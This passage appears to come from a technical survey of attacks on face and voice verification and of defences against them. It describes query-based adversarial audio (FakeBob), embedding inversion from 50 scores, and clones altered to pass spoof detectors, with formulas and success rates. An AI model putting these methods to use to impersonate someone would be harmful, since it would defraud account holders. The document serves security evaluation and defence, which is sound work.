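| Experiment | Share of pictures or frames | At least one success |
|---|---|---|
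| Glasses, 2016, with a threshold | 54% | 4 of 6 pairs (67%) |
| Generated glasses, 2019, with a threshold | 37% | 8 of 12 pairs (67%) |
| Infrared glasses, no threshold | 78% | 16 of 18 pairs (89%) |
| Ghost Attack on buffalo_l, FMR 1% | 7% | 27 of 100 videos (27%) |

The share of pictures approximates an attacker's chance of success on one try, and the last column approximates the chance for an attacker who can keep trying. If the phone locks after a few failures, the chance is between the two.

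Extra tries add little when the result hardly varies from picture to picture. In the infrared experiment, 12 of the 18 pairs succeeded in all ten pictures and two failed in all ten. In the 2016 experiment, wearer C passed as Carson Daly in every photo but as Clive Owen in only 16%, and in none with the threshold. An attacker's chances therefore depend heavily on whether they can choose the victim.

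## Laboratory attacks on speaker verification

A voice signal is usually distorted more than a face image before it reaches the matcher. The sound may pass through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone, or through a phone line that compresses it and removes frequencies above about 4,000 hertz, the upper half of the range of a typical research recording. Any of these stages can erase a carefully computed change to the audio, much as printing and lighting can spoil a pattern on glasses.

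Some voice logins use a fixed phrase, which an attacker can record and replay. Others accept any sentence. A third kind asks for a new random sentence each time and checks the answer with speech recognition software, so an attacker has to produce the right words in the victim's voice within seconds. An agent may also hear the call live, and a bank may play back the recording if the customer disputes a payment.

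### FakeBob

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Real Bob?*, presented FakeBob, an attack that later researchers have used as a yardstick. Most earlier adversarial attacks on speaker recognition needed white-box access, but FakeBob needs only the scores that the system returns. It starts from a recording of somebody else and adds faint noise until the matcher accepts the recording as the victim. For a one-to-one login, the search minimises this quantity:

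loss = max(θ − S(x), −κ)

Here θ is the threshold, S(x) is the score of recording x, and κ is a safety margin. With a threshold of 0.80 and a margin of 0.05, a recording that scores 0.60 has a loss of 0.20. The loss stops falling at −0.05, when the score reaches 0.85.

At each step, FakeBob estimates the gradient by submitting 50 noisy copies of the recording, one per query, in pairs with opposite noise. It averages the 50 noise patterns, weighting each by the loss it produced. The average points roughly in the direction that increases the loss, so FakeBob adjusts the recording slightly in the other direction.

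The formula contains the threshold, which a service does not normally reveal. Chen and colleagues therefore guess a value slightly above the score of a rejected recording and search until the score reaches it. They raise the guess and repeat until the system accepts an attempt, then use that attempt's score as their estimate. On one matcher, they set thresholds between 1.45 and 1.84, and the estimates were too high by only 0.02 or 0.03. An accurate estimate saves queries, because an attacker who aims too high searches longer than necessary.

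Chen and colleagues report a 99% success rate against three open-source matchers. Every attack on Talentedsoft, a commercial system, succeeded, with fewer than 2,500 queries on average. Attacks on two of the open-source matchers required about 4,300 and 1,900 queries when the matcher had to pick the speaker from a group or reject the recording. Attacks took longer when the attacker and victim were of different sexes.

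The conditions favoured the attacker because the thresholds on the open-source matchers accepted roughly 10% of strangers, about a thousand times the share that NIST's rules allow. The tests also used only five enrolled speakers and four impostors.

Hwang and colleagues later ran FakeBob against five newer matchers, at thresholds that accepted about 1% of strangers. The attack succeeded in 29 to 43 of 50 attempts per matcher and needed about 11,600 to 14,200 queries. The stricter thresholds and more accurate matchers probably explain most of the increase in queries.

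### A generator that runs the matcher backwards

FakeBob is slow because it searches raw audio. An ordinary speech generator only partly solves this problem because its settings do not correspond closely to the matcher's embeddings. Hwang and colleagues therefore trained an "inverse model", a generator that takes an embedding and returns speech from which a matcher should compute the same embedding.

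They started from YourTTS, the zero-shot synthesiser that was hardest to detect in ASVspoof 5 when detectors used pre-trained models. They fixed the sentence it spoke, so that only the voice could vary, and trained it to reduce two errors:

identity error = average of 1 − cos(F(v), F(v′))

structure error = average of |cos(F(vᵢ), F(vⱼ)) − cos(F(v′ᵢ), F(v′ⱼ))|

F is a matcher on the attacker's own computer, v is a real recording, and v′ is the generator's copy of that voice. If the identity error is low, each copy has nearly the same embedding as its original. If the structure error is low, any two copies are about as similar to each other as their originals are.

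A copy's similarity to its original averaged 0.40 before the training and 0.84 after it. Two real recordings averaged 0.65 if they came from the same person and 0.14 if they came from different people.

The structure error matters because the attacker's own matcher differs from the target. When Hwang and colleagues trained the generator on the identity error alone, the search succeeded at least 99% of the time on four target matchers but only 6% of the time on the fifth. Adding the structure error raised the success rate on the fifth to 100%. Without it, the generator had evidently adapted to peculiarities of the attacker's matcher.

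The next table compares searches through raw audio, ordinary YourTTS and the trained generator. Results are averages over five matchers, with 100 target recordings for each. The looser threshold is set at the equal error rate, and the stricter one is set to give more weight to keeping strangers out.

| Search space | Looser threshold: success | Queries | Stricter threshold: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
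| Raw audio | 100% | 6,300 | 100% | 13,600 |
| YourTTS | 97.0% | 4,400 | 72.6% | 11,000 |
| Trained generator | 100% | 300 | 100% | 800 |

This comparison is fairer than the one with FakeBob, which has to stay close to a source recording, because the raw-audio search could change the sound without limit. The trained generator still reduced the number of queries roughly twentyfold. At the stricter threshold, many searches with ordinary YourTTS failed even with a budget of 50,000 queries.

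### Fifty scores and no search

Hwang and colleagues' fastest attack does not search at all. The attacker submits 50 prepared recordings and notes their scores. Each score gives an equation for the victim's unknown embedding x:

sᵢ ≈ cos(F(bᵢ), x)

Here bᵢ is one of the prepared recordings and sᵢ is its score. The equation is approximate because the score comes from the target's matcher, while F is the attacker's own. Solving the 50 equations together gives an estimate of x, which the trained generator turns into speech.

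For example, Anna's three-number template (2, 1, 2) becomes about (0.67, 0.33, 0.67) when scaled to length 1. If three recordings had embeddings along the three axes, one along each, their scores would equal these coordinates. With only the first two scores, the attacker's best estimate would be (0.67, 0.33, 0), whose similarity to the template is about 0.75, just short of the 0.80 threshold.

The real embedding had 512 numbers, so 50 scores left most of it unknown. An estimate from 50 random directions should have a similarity of about √(50/512) = 0.31 to the true embedding, and Hwang and colleagues measured 0.30 to 0.32. This is low, but the looser thresholds correspond to similarities of only 0.33 to 0.39. These figures come from different matchers and are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the estimate starts not far below those thresholds.

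The generator seems to compensate for the distortion in the embedding. It was trained on embeddings of real voices, so it may turn a distorted embedding into a plausible voice with a similar embedding. Hwang and colleagues offer this explanation without a full theory. They tested it by adding artificial errors of up to 40 degrees to embeddings, and the generator still worked well. A similarity of 0.31 corresponds to an error of about 72 degrees, so the attack distorts embeddings more than the test did.

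| Target matcher | Equal error rate | Success, looser threshold | Success, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redim-S | 1.54% | 91.65% | 59.83% |
| Redim-M | 1.31% | 85.47% | 44.33% |
| SimAMResNet34 | 1.16% | 76.23% | 34.54% |
| Titanet-L | 0.82% | 68.46% | 17.03% |
| SimAMResNet100 | 0.76% | 62.23% | 19.86% |

The paper's main result, a 91.65% success rate, is for the least accurate matcher at the looser threshold. The average across all five matchers is 77% at that threshold and 35% at the stricter one. At the looser threshold, the more accurate the matcher, the less often the attack succeeds, because the threshold is set at each matcher's equal error rate, where a more accurate matcher also accepts fewer strangers. Even the most accurate of the five accepts about 0.8% of strangers at that threshold, 76 times the one in 10,000 that NIST's rules allow. At NIST's limit, the average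 success rate would probably be well below 77%.

The main advantage of Hwang and colleagues' attack over FakeBob is speed. In their direct comparison, it impersonated 36 to 46 of 50 targets per matcher, only slightly more than FakeBob, but FakeBob used more than 10,000 queries per target.

### Assumptions and further tests

Neither method requires a recording of the victim, so even someone who has never spoken in public could be at risk. But the attacker must be able to submit arbitrary sounds against a chosen customer's template and see the exact score each time. A limit of three or six attempts would stop both methods. Random prompts at login might also stop the 50-score attack, because the prepared recordings would contain the wrong words and the system might refuse to score them.

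Hwang and colleagues also trained a Chinese generator and attacked two Chinese matchers. The search succeeded every time, with averages of 200 to 1,400 queries. The 50-score attack succeeded 71% and 88% of the time at the looser thresholds, but only 4% and 17% at the stricter ones.

They also used the English generator against a matcher trained only on Chinese speech. The 50-score attack succeeded 60.24% of the time at the looser of two thresholds and 0.06% at the stricter one. Neither figure is a good guide to how the attack would perform against a real login, because the researchers set both thresholds on English recordings, which this matcher handled so badly that it rejected 60% of genuine speakers at the stricter threshold.

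Hwang and colleagues did not test any commercial service. They report that Microsoft and Amazon had restricted such testing by early 2025, and that two smaller companies, Picovoice and Phonexia, did not give permission. They included public models from Alibaba and NVIDIA as the nearest substitute. They expect the attacks to work on commercial products because the underlying models are similar. This is reasonable for the matchers, but a product also has its own threshold, attempt limits and often a spoof detector.

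The researchers ran a small test with one spoof detector trained on the 2019 ASVspoof data. It flagged 55.90% of samples from ordinary YourTTS, 12.55% of samples from the trained generator and 8.05% of genuine recordings. Training the generator had changed its vocoder, which produces the final waveform, and may have removed the traces that the detector had learned to recognize. The researchers call the test a prototype and do not conclude that detectors in general would fail.

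### Cloned speech altered to pass spoof detectors

A bank is unlikely to show callers their scores or allow 50 failed attempts in a row. *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2023) presents an attack designed for these stricter conditions. The attacker sees only "accepted" or "rejected", has three or six attempts, and must answer a random prompt within seconds. He does have recordings of the victim, and a good clone requires about 15 minutes of audio.

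An attacker's spoken answer has to pass the speaker matcher, a spoof detector and software that checks the words. Voice clones often fool the matcher, so Kassis and Hengartner concentrated on the spoof detector. They suspected that detectors rely on a few simple differences between human and machine speech, such as pauses that are too silent, and they altered the clones to remove these differences. The ASVspoof 5 organisers had a similar concern and trimmed silences from their recordings.

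Kassis and Hengartner apply seven alterations, which together take about four seconds. Most are ordinary sound processing and need no information about the target. Only the last involves optimisation, and it uses a matcher of their own. Malafide, by contrast, computes its filter against a particular detector.

In one study, 14 detectors were tested on 474 voice clones made from ASVspoof 2019 recordings. The detectors accepted between 1.9% and 4.0% of the unaltered clones as genuine, and between 11.6% and 65.8% of the altered ones. For AASIST, the rate rose from 2.3% to 24.9%. The most resistant detector used a large pre-trained speech model, the approach that also did best in ASVspoof 5.

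The alterations only slightly reduced the clones' resemblance to the victim. Amazon Connect Voice ID, a commercial service for call centres, accepted 69.2% of the unaltered clones and 65.3% of the altered ones. Speech recognition software could also still transcribe most of the altered clones. In a sample of 25, Google's software transcribed 76% correctly and Microsoft's 96%.

Kassis and Hengartner did not actually make repeated attempts on a complete system. They calculated the chance of success within n attempts:

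chance = 1 − (1 − 0.86p)ⁿ

Here p is the share of samples that passed both the matcher and the spoof detector, and 0.86 is the average success rate for the words. The chance of success within six attempts ranges from 9.6% to 99.3% across 70 combinations of matcher and detector, so the often-quoted 99% comes from the most vulnerable combinations. With Voice ID and the most resistant detector, the chance is 8.6% within three attempts and 16.5% within six.

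The formula treats the attempts as independent. Kassis and Hengartner justify this because an attacker can make new clones with different software or recordings. But if a victim's clones all succeeded or failed together, the chance of success would stay at its one-attempt level, about 57% for the most vulnerable combination and 3% for Voice ID with the most resistant detector.

The University of Waterloo's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?* reports a success rate of 10% for one four-second attack on Amazon Connect, rising to over 40% in less than 30 seconds. These figures closely match the calculated rates for Voice ID combined with a research version of AASIST, which are 10% for one attempt and 46% for six. Voice ID had no spoof detector of its own at the time, so the more relevant figure for the actual service is the 69.2% of ordinary clones that its matcher accepted.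 Amazon added a detector after the researchers reported their findings, but the researchers did not test the new version.

Kassis and Hengartner also asked 20 people whether pairs of recordings came from the same speaker. The table shows how often they answered "different".

| Pair | Judged to be different speakers |
|---|---|
| Two genuine recordings of one person | 18% |
| Genuine recording and unaltered clone | 30% |
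| Genuine recording and altered clone | 50% |
| Genuine recordings of two people | 74% |

The alterations made the clones less convincing to people, although listeners still failed to identify them as another speaker in half of their answers. The listeners knew that some samples were machine-made, and an investigator of a disputed payment might suspect the same. The percentages are rough because the test had only six speakers and 20 listeners.

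### Losses over the air and by phone

All the success rates so far come from files fed straight into the software, so they describe injection attacks. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, tested such files by playing them through the air. They made adversarial recordings against four matchers and replayed them in a soundproof studio, with the phone 30 centimetres from the loudspeaker. The table gives averages over nine combinations of loudspeaker and phone.

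| How the recording was made | Success as a file | Success over the air |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the target, RawNet | 100% | 33.5% |
| Full access to the target, three other matchers | 100% | 100% |
| Optimised on three substitute matchers | 66.7% to 88.9% | 57.8% to 79.5% |
| Optimised on one substitute matcher | 11.2% to 78.2% | 9.0% to 65.7% |

RawNet learns directly from the waveform, while the other three matchers use features modelled on human hearing. Wang and colleagues think these features are less sensitive to distortion from playback, so attacks on those three matchers are more likely to still work when played back.

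When played over the air, recordings made without access to RawNet fooled it 79.5% of the time, compared with 33.5% for recordings made with full access. The search stopped as soon as a file passed, so the full-access recordings may have passed only narrowly. The recordings made without access had to fool three different matchers, so they probably depended less on fine detail.

Attackers can recover some of the loss by including playback in the optimisation. Wang and colleagues trained a network to imitate the loudspeakers and phones, which raised the success rate against RawNet from 33.5% to 66.9% when the attacker had full access to it. Against ECAPA, another matcher, the success rate for recordings made without access to it rose from 57.8% to 75.8%.

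A quiet studio and a short distance are close to ideal conditions for an attacker. In the rooms simulated by Marras and colleagues, the success rate fell much further when they had not allowed for playback in advance. FakeBob also worked over the air against some systems, but not with every recording. In its listening test, people compared altered recordings with unaltered ones. Kassis and Hengartner report that 54% of listeners heard a different speaker when the altered recording still worked after playback, compared with about 30% when it did not. Changes strong enough to work over the air may also be easier to hear.

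A phone line can weaken spoof detectors as well as attacks. Kassis and Hengartner sent their 474 samples through real phone calls and tested eight spoof detectors suited to phone audio. The table shows the average share of samples that the detectors let through.

| Samples | As files | By phone |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered clones | 2.4% | 9.5% |
| Altered clones | 28.7% | 27.7% |

The researchers describe the attack as less successful by phone, but their results show this for only three of the eight detectors. The other five passed more of the altered clones by phone than before. Seven of the eight also passed more of the unaltered clones, probably because the phone line removed some of the traces they detect. The exception was again the detector with the large pre-trained model, which passed 1.5% of unaltered and 6.0% of altered clones. These figures are for the detectors alone, and a caller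 would also have to pass the matcher.

### Speech sounds and phrase length

The words may also affect how easily an attack changes a speaker's apparent identity. In *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) altered recordings of 109 people so that speech recognition software would transcribe each recording as one of 16 chosen phrases. They then tested how well two speaker matchers still recognised the original speaker at a false match rate of 0.1%.

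The researchers conclude that fricatives (such as "s", "sh" and "f"), affricates ("ch" and "j") and pairs such as "b" and "p" change a speaker's apparent identity most, while phrases rich in vowels change it least. After an attack targeting the phrase "open the door", both matchers still recognised every speaker. After an attack targeting a 19-word sentence full of consonant clusters, one matcher recognised only 44% of speakers and the other 72%.

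Length may explain much of this difference. The phrase "shhh she sees the sea fish" is mostly fricatives, but it is short, and the matchers still recognised 99% and 100% of speakers. The evidence that long, complicated phrases shift identity more is therefore better than the evidence about particular sounds. Recognition also fell as the added noise became stronger.

The attack moved voices away from their own templates but not towards anyone else's, which makes it closer to concealment than to impersonation. It is too early to use this result to choose safer login phrases. The study does show that changing the words the software recognizes can also affect how it identifies the speaker. An attacker who has to pass both the word check and the voice check may therefore face a trade-off, similar to the one that limited Malafide, between passing the matcher and passing the spoof detector.

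### When the system returns only a decision

The 50-score attack cannot be run on a system that returns only accept or reject decisions, because the attacker needs the scores to set up the equations. At a threshold that admits 1% of strangers, the system would probably reject nearly all 50 recordings, so the attacker would learn almost nothing about the victim's embedding.

An attacker who sees only accept or reject decisions can still search for a sample that passes, but the search is slow. Hwang and colleagues list one such attack, Occam, which needs at least 10,000 queries and a recording of the victim. The attacker can also prepare the sample on a substitute matcher. FakeBob's success rate was 99% with access to scores, but fell to between 34% and 68% when Chen and colleagues transferred its recordings to other systems. That range excludes one-to-one verification on Microsoft Azure, the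 task most like a login.

| Attack | What the system returns | Recording of the victim | Submissions to the target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeBob, Chen and colleagues' tests | Score | Not needed | About 1,900 to 4,300 | 99% |
| Search with the trained generator, Hwang and colleagues | Score | Not needed | About 300 to 800 | 100% |
| 50-score attack, Hwang and colleagues | Score | Not needed | 50, then one attempt | 62% to 92%, or 17% to 60% at stricter thresholds |
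| FakeBob by transfer, Chen and colleagues | Decision | Needed | One attempt | 34% to 68%, excluding Azure verification |
| Altered clones, Kassis and Hengartner | Decision | Needed | Up to six | 10% to 99%, calculated |

The thresholds differ too much to rank these attacks by success rate, but the third column consistently shows that attackers need a recording of the victim when a system hides its scores. Kamel and colleagues, who surveyed 86 studies, likewise conclude that cloned voices succeed without access to the model, while adversarial changes are most effective with full access. Hiding scores therefore protects people whose voices are hard to obtain, but it does much less for someone with 15 minutes of speech online, because Kassis and Hengartner's attack never used scores. Even against the most resistant of their 14 detectors, the attack's calculated success rate within six attempts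 was 16% to 43%, depending on the matcher.

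## Experiments on defences against optimised inputs

A defence can stop every attack in an experiment and still fail once attackers learn about it. Researchers therefore test defences in two ways. In the simpler test, they optimise inputs against the undefended system and count how many still work on the defended one. In an adaptive evaluation, they assume that the attacker knows about the defence and includes it in the search. Suppose Anna's bank cleans every picture with some process g before the matcher receives it. If Ben is unaware of this, he still tries to raise s(x + δ, Anna). If he knows, he solves this problem instead:

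maximise over δ: s(g(x + δ), Anna)

The second test better indicates lasting security, because attackers can study a product and its defences for as long as it is on sale.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the matcher itself. The computer attacks the current version of the model, adds the altered samples to the training data with their correct identities, adjusts the model and attacks it again. For a model with internal values θ, the aim is:

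minimise over θ: the average over training samples x of [the highest loss(θ, x + δ) for any allowed δ]

The loss is high when the model gets the identity wrong. The model learns to resist only the changes the designer allowed for, and Kilany and Mahfouz warn that other kinds of attack may still work.

An experiment from 2021 supports the warning. Earlier researchers had made a face recogniser more resistant to adversarial eyeglasses by training it on faces partly covered by a computed rectangle. In *FACESEC*, Tong, Chen and colleagues retrained five recognisers in this way and attacked them with simulated eyeglass frames, stickers and cloth masks with a coloured grid. The retrained VGGFace still identified more than 70% of people with frames or stickers, but masks fooled it and three of the other retrained models more than 70% of the time. For the fifth model, FaceNet, retraining reduced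 the masks' success rate from 100% to 24%, but frames and stickers worked better than masks.

In *StyleAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained face matchers to withstand edits such as slight ageing or a change of pose. Under the paper's own strongest edits, an undefended ResNet matcher recognised 39.5% of people in one photo collection, and the trained version recognised 50.7%. In a second collection, the rate rose only from 34.6% to 35.3%. The training did not reduce the number of unaltered pictures recognised. Each model took about four days to train on eight graphics processors.

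The defence helped much less when the attacker knew about it. Against DiffPrivate, an editing attack not used in the training, an undefended matcher called RepVGG recognised 38.0% of people. The version trained to resist attacks recognised 88.9% when the attacker had optimised against the undefended model, but only 50.0% when the attacker had optimised against the trained one. Testing only with unaware attackers would have overstated the defence's benefit about fourfold, showing a gain of 51 percentage points instead of 12.

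These figures exaggerate the weakness somewhat, because people also found the most strongly edited faces hard to match. They measure concealment, which Shapira and colleagues chose because an attacker who accepts any wrong answer should be harder to stop than one who needs a particular match. But concealment and impersonation are partly separate aims. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, a 2026 paper on altered face pictures, cites experiments in which successful impersonation did not guarantee concealment, so a picture can match both the victim and the attacker. A matcher that still recognises Ben in an altered picture might therefore also accept him as Anna.

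For voices, *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined adversarial training with feature compression. The team, which included several of FakeBob's designers, used a model that picks the speaker from 251 people. Feature compression groups similar moments of a recording and replaces each group with its average. The grouping starts from random points, so the result varies from run to run.

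| Model | Correct on normal recordings | Correct under a 100-step white-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.06% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.67% | 53.83% |
| Adversarial training and feature compression | 97.81% | 85.50% |

The attack was adaptive, averaging over 50 random groupings at each step. Adversarial training alone raised the error on normal recordings from 0.94% to 4.33%, and combining the two defences reduced it to 2.19%. When the researchers tuned the attack further, the combination's advantage under attack shrank from about 32 percentage points to 14. This is still good evidence that the defences work better together, but the experiment tested identification from a fixed list of speakers, not login with an acceptance threshold.

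### Cleaning or re-encoding the input

An optimised change often depends on fine detail, so a service can try to destroy that detail before the matcher processes the sample. It can compress a picture as a JPEG, resize it, or add noise and then remove it with a generative model. The standard way for attackers to counter this is to average over the possible transformations during optimisation, as Athalye and colleagues did for rotation and lighting.

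Results for faces depend heavily on the attack. Shapira and colleagues tried JPEG compression, blurring and similar filters against attackers who did not know about them. The filters raised the matcher's recognition rate by up to 31.5 percentage points under DiffPrivate, but by at most 6 points under the team's own attack. DiffPrivate seems to add faint pixel noise along with its visible edits, and filters remove the noise. DiffPure, which adds noise and reconstructs the face, raised the recognition rate by up to 36.6 points under DiffPrivate and lowered it by up to 6 under the team's attack.

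Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, compared ways of cleaning voice recordings. They noticed that in methods which add noise and then remove it, adding the noise provides most of the protection. They therefore trained a network to choose part of the noise, and mixed it with the recording:

cleaned recording = a × recording + b × noise, where a² + b² = 1

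The network learns noise that keeps both genuine and attacked recordings close to the true speaker's embedding. The table gives the matcher's equal error rate for genuine recordings and for recordings altered by a 50-step white-box attack.

| Cleaning method | Genuine recordings | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% | – |
| Random noise | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% |
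| AudioPure, noise then removal | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% |
| Learned noise, one step | 1.75% | 4.45% | 11.15% |
| Learned noise, two steps | 2.40% | 4.10% | 9.35% |

Random noise did best against an attacker unaware of the defence but failed the adaptive test, where its error was more than ten times as high. Learned noise applied in two steps did better on that test, but its error of 9.35% was still nearly four times its error on genuine recordings. An attacker who averaged each step of the attack over many draws of the noise might raise that error further.

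The recordings that beat random noise no longer worked when Bai and colleagues removed the noise, and the error was only 2.40%. A service could use this by scoring each recording with and without cleaning and requiring both scores to pass. An attacker who knew the rule could optimise for both scores, but that is harder.

An attacker who sees only the system's scores is easier to stop. A two-step defence using learned noise cut FakeBob's success rate from 76.6% to 2.4%, but this test used FakeBob without adapting it to the defence. Chen and colleagues tested both unadapted and adapted versions against AAC compression at a constant bit rate. Their model correctly identified 76.4% of recordings altered by the unadapted FakeBob, but only 23.1% when FakeBob made its queries through the compression. Defences with a random element resisted the adapted FakeBob much better, because random changes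 inside the system obscure the small differences in score that guide its search.

Cleaning takes little time. Bai and colleagues' method needs about 0.14 seconds for a ten-second recording on a data-centre processor. The greater drawback is that errors for genuine speakers rise from 1.25% to 2.40% with the most robust version. Kilany and Mahfouz describe limiting such losses in accuracy by cleaning only samples that a detector has flagged.

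### Detectors of adversarial audio and images

One kind of detector scores a recording before and after cleaning and raises an alarm if the score changes a lot, because cleaning should barely affect genuine speech but should remove an optimised change. Bai and colleagues detected 96.6% of attacks this way, at a setting that flagged 1% of genuine recordings. The attacks had targeted the same matcher that the detector used for its scores, and the attacker did not know about the check.

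Wang and colleagues, who replayed adversarial recordings in a soundproof studio, tested a detector of this type under less favourable conditions in 2025. Their collection, AdvSV 2.0, contains 629,735 adversarial recordings totalling 800 hours. They played all but about 45,000 through one of three loudspeakers, priced from about $50 to $300, and recorded them on one of three phones. The attacks targeted four matchers, but the detector compared scores from only one. It missed 30.0% of attacks and flagged 12.1% of genuine recordings. A recording optimised against a different matcher may barely change its score on the detector's own matcher, which leaves the detector little to detect.

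Their own detector doesn't use the matcher's scores. It learns what genuine speech looks like and treats anything too different as an attack. A network f turns each recording into a point, and training draws the points for genuine speech into a small sphere with centre c and radius R. The detector flags a recording x when:

distance between f(x) and c > R

The researchers refined this by using separate spheres for features from different layers of a pre-trained speech model. They also brought the spheres for two sources of genuine speech, audiobooks and YouTube videos, close together.

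The detector was trained only on genuine speech. Its equal error rate on the attacks was 11.2%, compared with 19.8% for the score-change detector and 37.4% for a simple version with one sphere. But it wrongly flagged 19.9% of genuine YouTube recordings, compared with 2.6% of genuine audiobook recordings, even though its training had included speech from both sources.

The 11.2% is useful evidence about attackers who ignore the detector. Wang and colleagues optimised every recording against matchers alone, so the figure does not cover an attacker who also tries to keep the recording inside the sphere. The Malafide filter is an equivalent attack on detectors of synthetic speech, and it had considerable success.

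Picture detectors, many of which are models trained to distinguish genuine pictures from altered ones, face similar difficulties. Shapira and colleagues note that detectors of generated faces often do poorly on pictures from unfamiliar generators, and that white-box attackers can evade them. Even correctly detecting an edit may not help, because many people use beauty filters and a service that rejected every edited selfie would turn away a lot of genuine customers.

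### A face in the wrong place

Most spoof detectors examine only the cropped face. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack that can be detected from the rest of the picture. The attacker hides his own face and wears a T-shirt with the victim's face printed on it. The printed face is not optimised, but the defence could also catch an optimised pattern printed in the same place.

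One study used 100 shirts with computer-generated faces. Eight people wore them in eight poses, which gave 1,608 attacks. Another 19 presentations per pose gave 152 genuine pictures for comparison. Three face-finding programs almost always found the face on the shirt. When the wearers covered their own faces with their hands, the programs found the real face in only 8% of pictures on average, but they still found 97% of real faces when the wearers had surgical masks on. In an earlier study it cites, two matchers accepted about 99% of shirts when the attacker had the victim's reference picture.

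The new check uses one program to find faces and another to find whole people. It measures the vertical distance from the top of the person to the top of the lowest face. In a picture 720 rows high, a genuine user might begin at row 100 and their face at row 110, a distance of 10 rows. If an attacker in the same position wears a shirt with a face on it at row 400, the distance is 300 rows. Covering the real face doesn't help the attacker, because the top of the head remains visible.

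The check separated all the attacks from all the genuine pictures. Earlier detectors, including some that used depth, had equal error rates of at least 12.5% on the same shirts. This is strong evidence that the position of a face is a better cue than its texture for this attack, but weak evidence about error rates in use. The researchers chose the best threshold using the same pictures they used to measure success, and everyone stood alone in a bright room in front of a white wall. Even with no errors among 19 genuine people, the check could still wrongly reject as many as 15% of users, at the 95% confidence level.

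The result should carry over best to a border gate or a door with a fixed camera and room for one person. In a phone login, the attacker holds the camera and could probably leave his head out of the picture, so that the visible part of his body began just above the printed face. A second person in the background could also cause a false alarm. The check cannot stop somebody who holds a printed photo in front of his own face, because the photo is where a face should be. Ibsen and colleagues therefore suggest adding the check to ordinary spoof detectors.

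### Depth, infrared and several microphones

Adding a second kind of sensor can make an attack harder without changing the matcher. A depth camera can reject a flat print whatever its colours, but its response to printed cloth is less predictable because, as Ibsen and colleagues note, an attacker can push a hand or an object under a T-shirt to give the printed face some relief. Yang and colleagues' 3D-printed pieces also passed access-control systems with several sensors, and Li and colleagues used light to add false points to a measured face.

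Ordinary phone screens give off very little near-infrared light, so a replayed video looks dark to a near-infrared camera. This makes infrared a good defence against screen replays, but it is a poor one against printed patterns that an attacker wears, as Cohen and Sharif showed with their grey glasses.

Two or more microphones can show where a voice comes from. With microphones 14 centimetres apart, sound from one side reaches the farther one up to 0.0004 seconds later, a delay of six or seven measurements at 16,000 measurements per second. A phone could use this delay to check that the voice comes from the direction of the user's mouth. This would reveal a loudspeaker off to one side but not one held at mouth height. A bank's call centre usually receives a single channel, so it cannot make the comparison.

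An injection attack needs no physical object, but the attacker has to make the image consistent with the depth map, or the two microphones' signals consistent with each other.

### Random challenges

A challenge requires the user to do something unpredictable, such as turning the head in a given direction or reading out a new sentence. This works well against recordings. If the user must make three head movements in a row, each chosen from four, there are 4³ = 64 possible sequences. An attacker with a video of one sequence has a 1 in 64 chance of success at each login, or about an 8% chance of succeeding at least once in five logins.

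Live manipulation undermines this calculation. Face-swapping software starts with video of the attacker, so when he turns his head, the swapped face turns too. Voice conversion keeps the words he speaks. If the software is fast enough, he can use both to respond to any instruction that he could follow without them. The challenge then has to expose errors in the fake, for example by asking the user to pass a hand in front of the face, or by flashing random colours on the screen and checking their reflection on the skin.

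Kassis and Hengartner's alterations to synthetic speech took four seconds, so an attacker may need very little time. A service could demand a faster answer, but it would then reject genuine customers who read slowly, and an attacker with a faster computer could still meet the limit.

### Scores, thresholds and attempt limits

The simplest defence that doesn't need a better model is a stricter threshold. Ibsen and colleagues cite a test of two commercial face systems with custom silicone masks of eight people. In the worst case, a system accepted 28.2% of the masks when its threshold was set for a false accept rate of 0.1%, but a threshold set for 0.01% stopped them. A stricter threshold also rejects more genuine users.

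A service can also return only "accepted" or "rejected". This withholds the scores that FakeBob and the 50-score attack need, without inconveniencing customers. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025), an attack that constructs a face from returned scores succeeded against one adversarially trained matcher but failed against others. The paper's explanation is that only some matchers return scores from which an attacker can construct a matching face. Hiding scores does not affect an attacker who prepares a sample on his own copy of the matcher.

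Attempt limits are very effective against searches. Chen and colleagues let FakeBob run for up to 200 rounds of 50 scored samples, or 10,000 submissions. A limit of five would stop it a tenth of the way through the first round. The same limit also defeats the 50-score attack, because the attacker can collect only four scores before using the fifth attempt to log in. By the formula for random directions, four scores would give an estimate of the victim's 512-number embedding with a similarity of about √(4/512) = 0.09 to the real one, compared with 0.31 for fifty scores.

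The limit is weaker if the count of failures returns to zero whenever the real customer logs in. An attacker can then make four submissions, wait for a login and make four more. Collecting 50 scores would take 13 rounds, or about two weeks if the customer logs in daily. A service can prevent this by keeping a separate count of failures over a longer period.

A limit on attempts does not help against a sample that works the first time. Wang and colleagues used substitute matchers to optimise recordings for playback, and these recordings fooled a new matcher 76% to 81% of the time without any prior queries to it. Against a weaker attack, a lower limit gives the attacker fewer chances, but a limit of one attempt would also lock out every customer whose first picture was poor.

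### Device keys and second factors

Binding the biometric to a device changes what the attacker has to steal. When Anna enrols, her phone creates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private key in a protected chip and sends the public key to the bank. At each login, the bank sends a new random number. The phone checks Anna's face, and the chip signs the number with the private key only if the check succeeds. The bank verifies the signature with the public key.

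A perfect copy of Anna's face is then useless on Ben's phone, which lacks her key. Ben must obtain or take control of her phone, so he can no longer attack thousands of accounts from his own computer. Account recovery becomes the weak point, because if Anna loses her phone and the bank lets her register a new one with a selfie, Ben can attack the selfie check instead. This defence also does not protect account opening, because a new applicant has no registered key.

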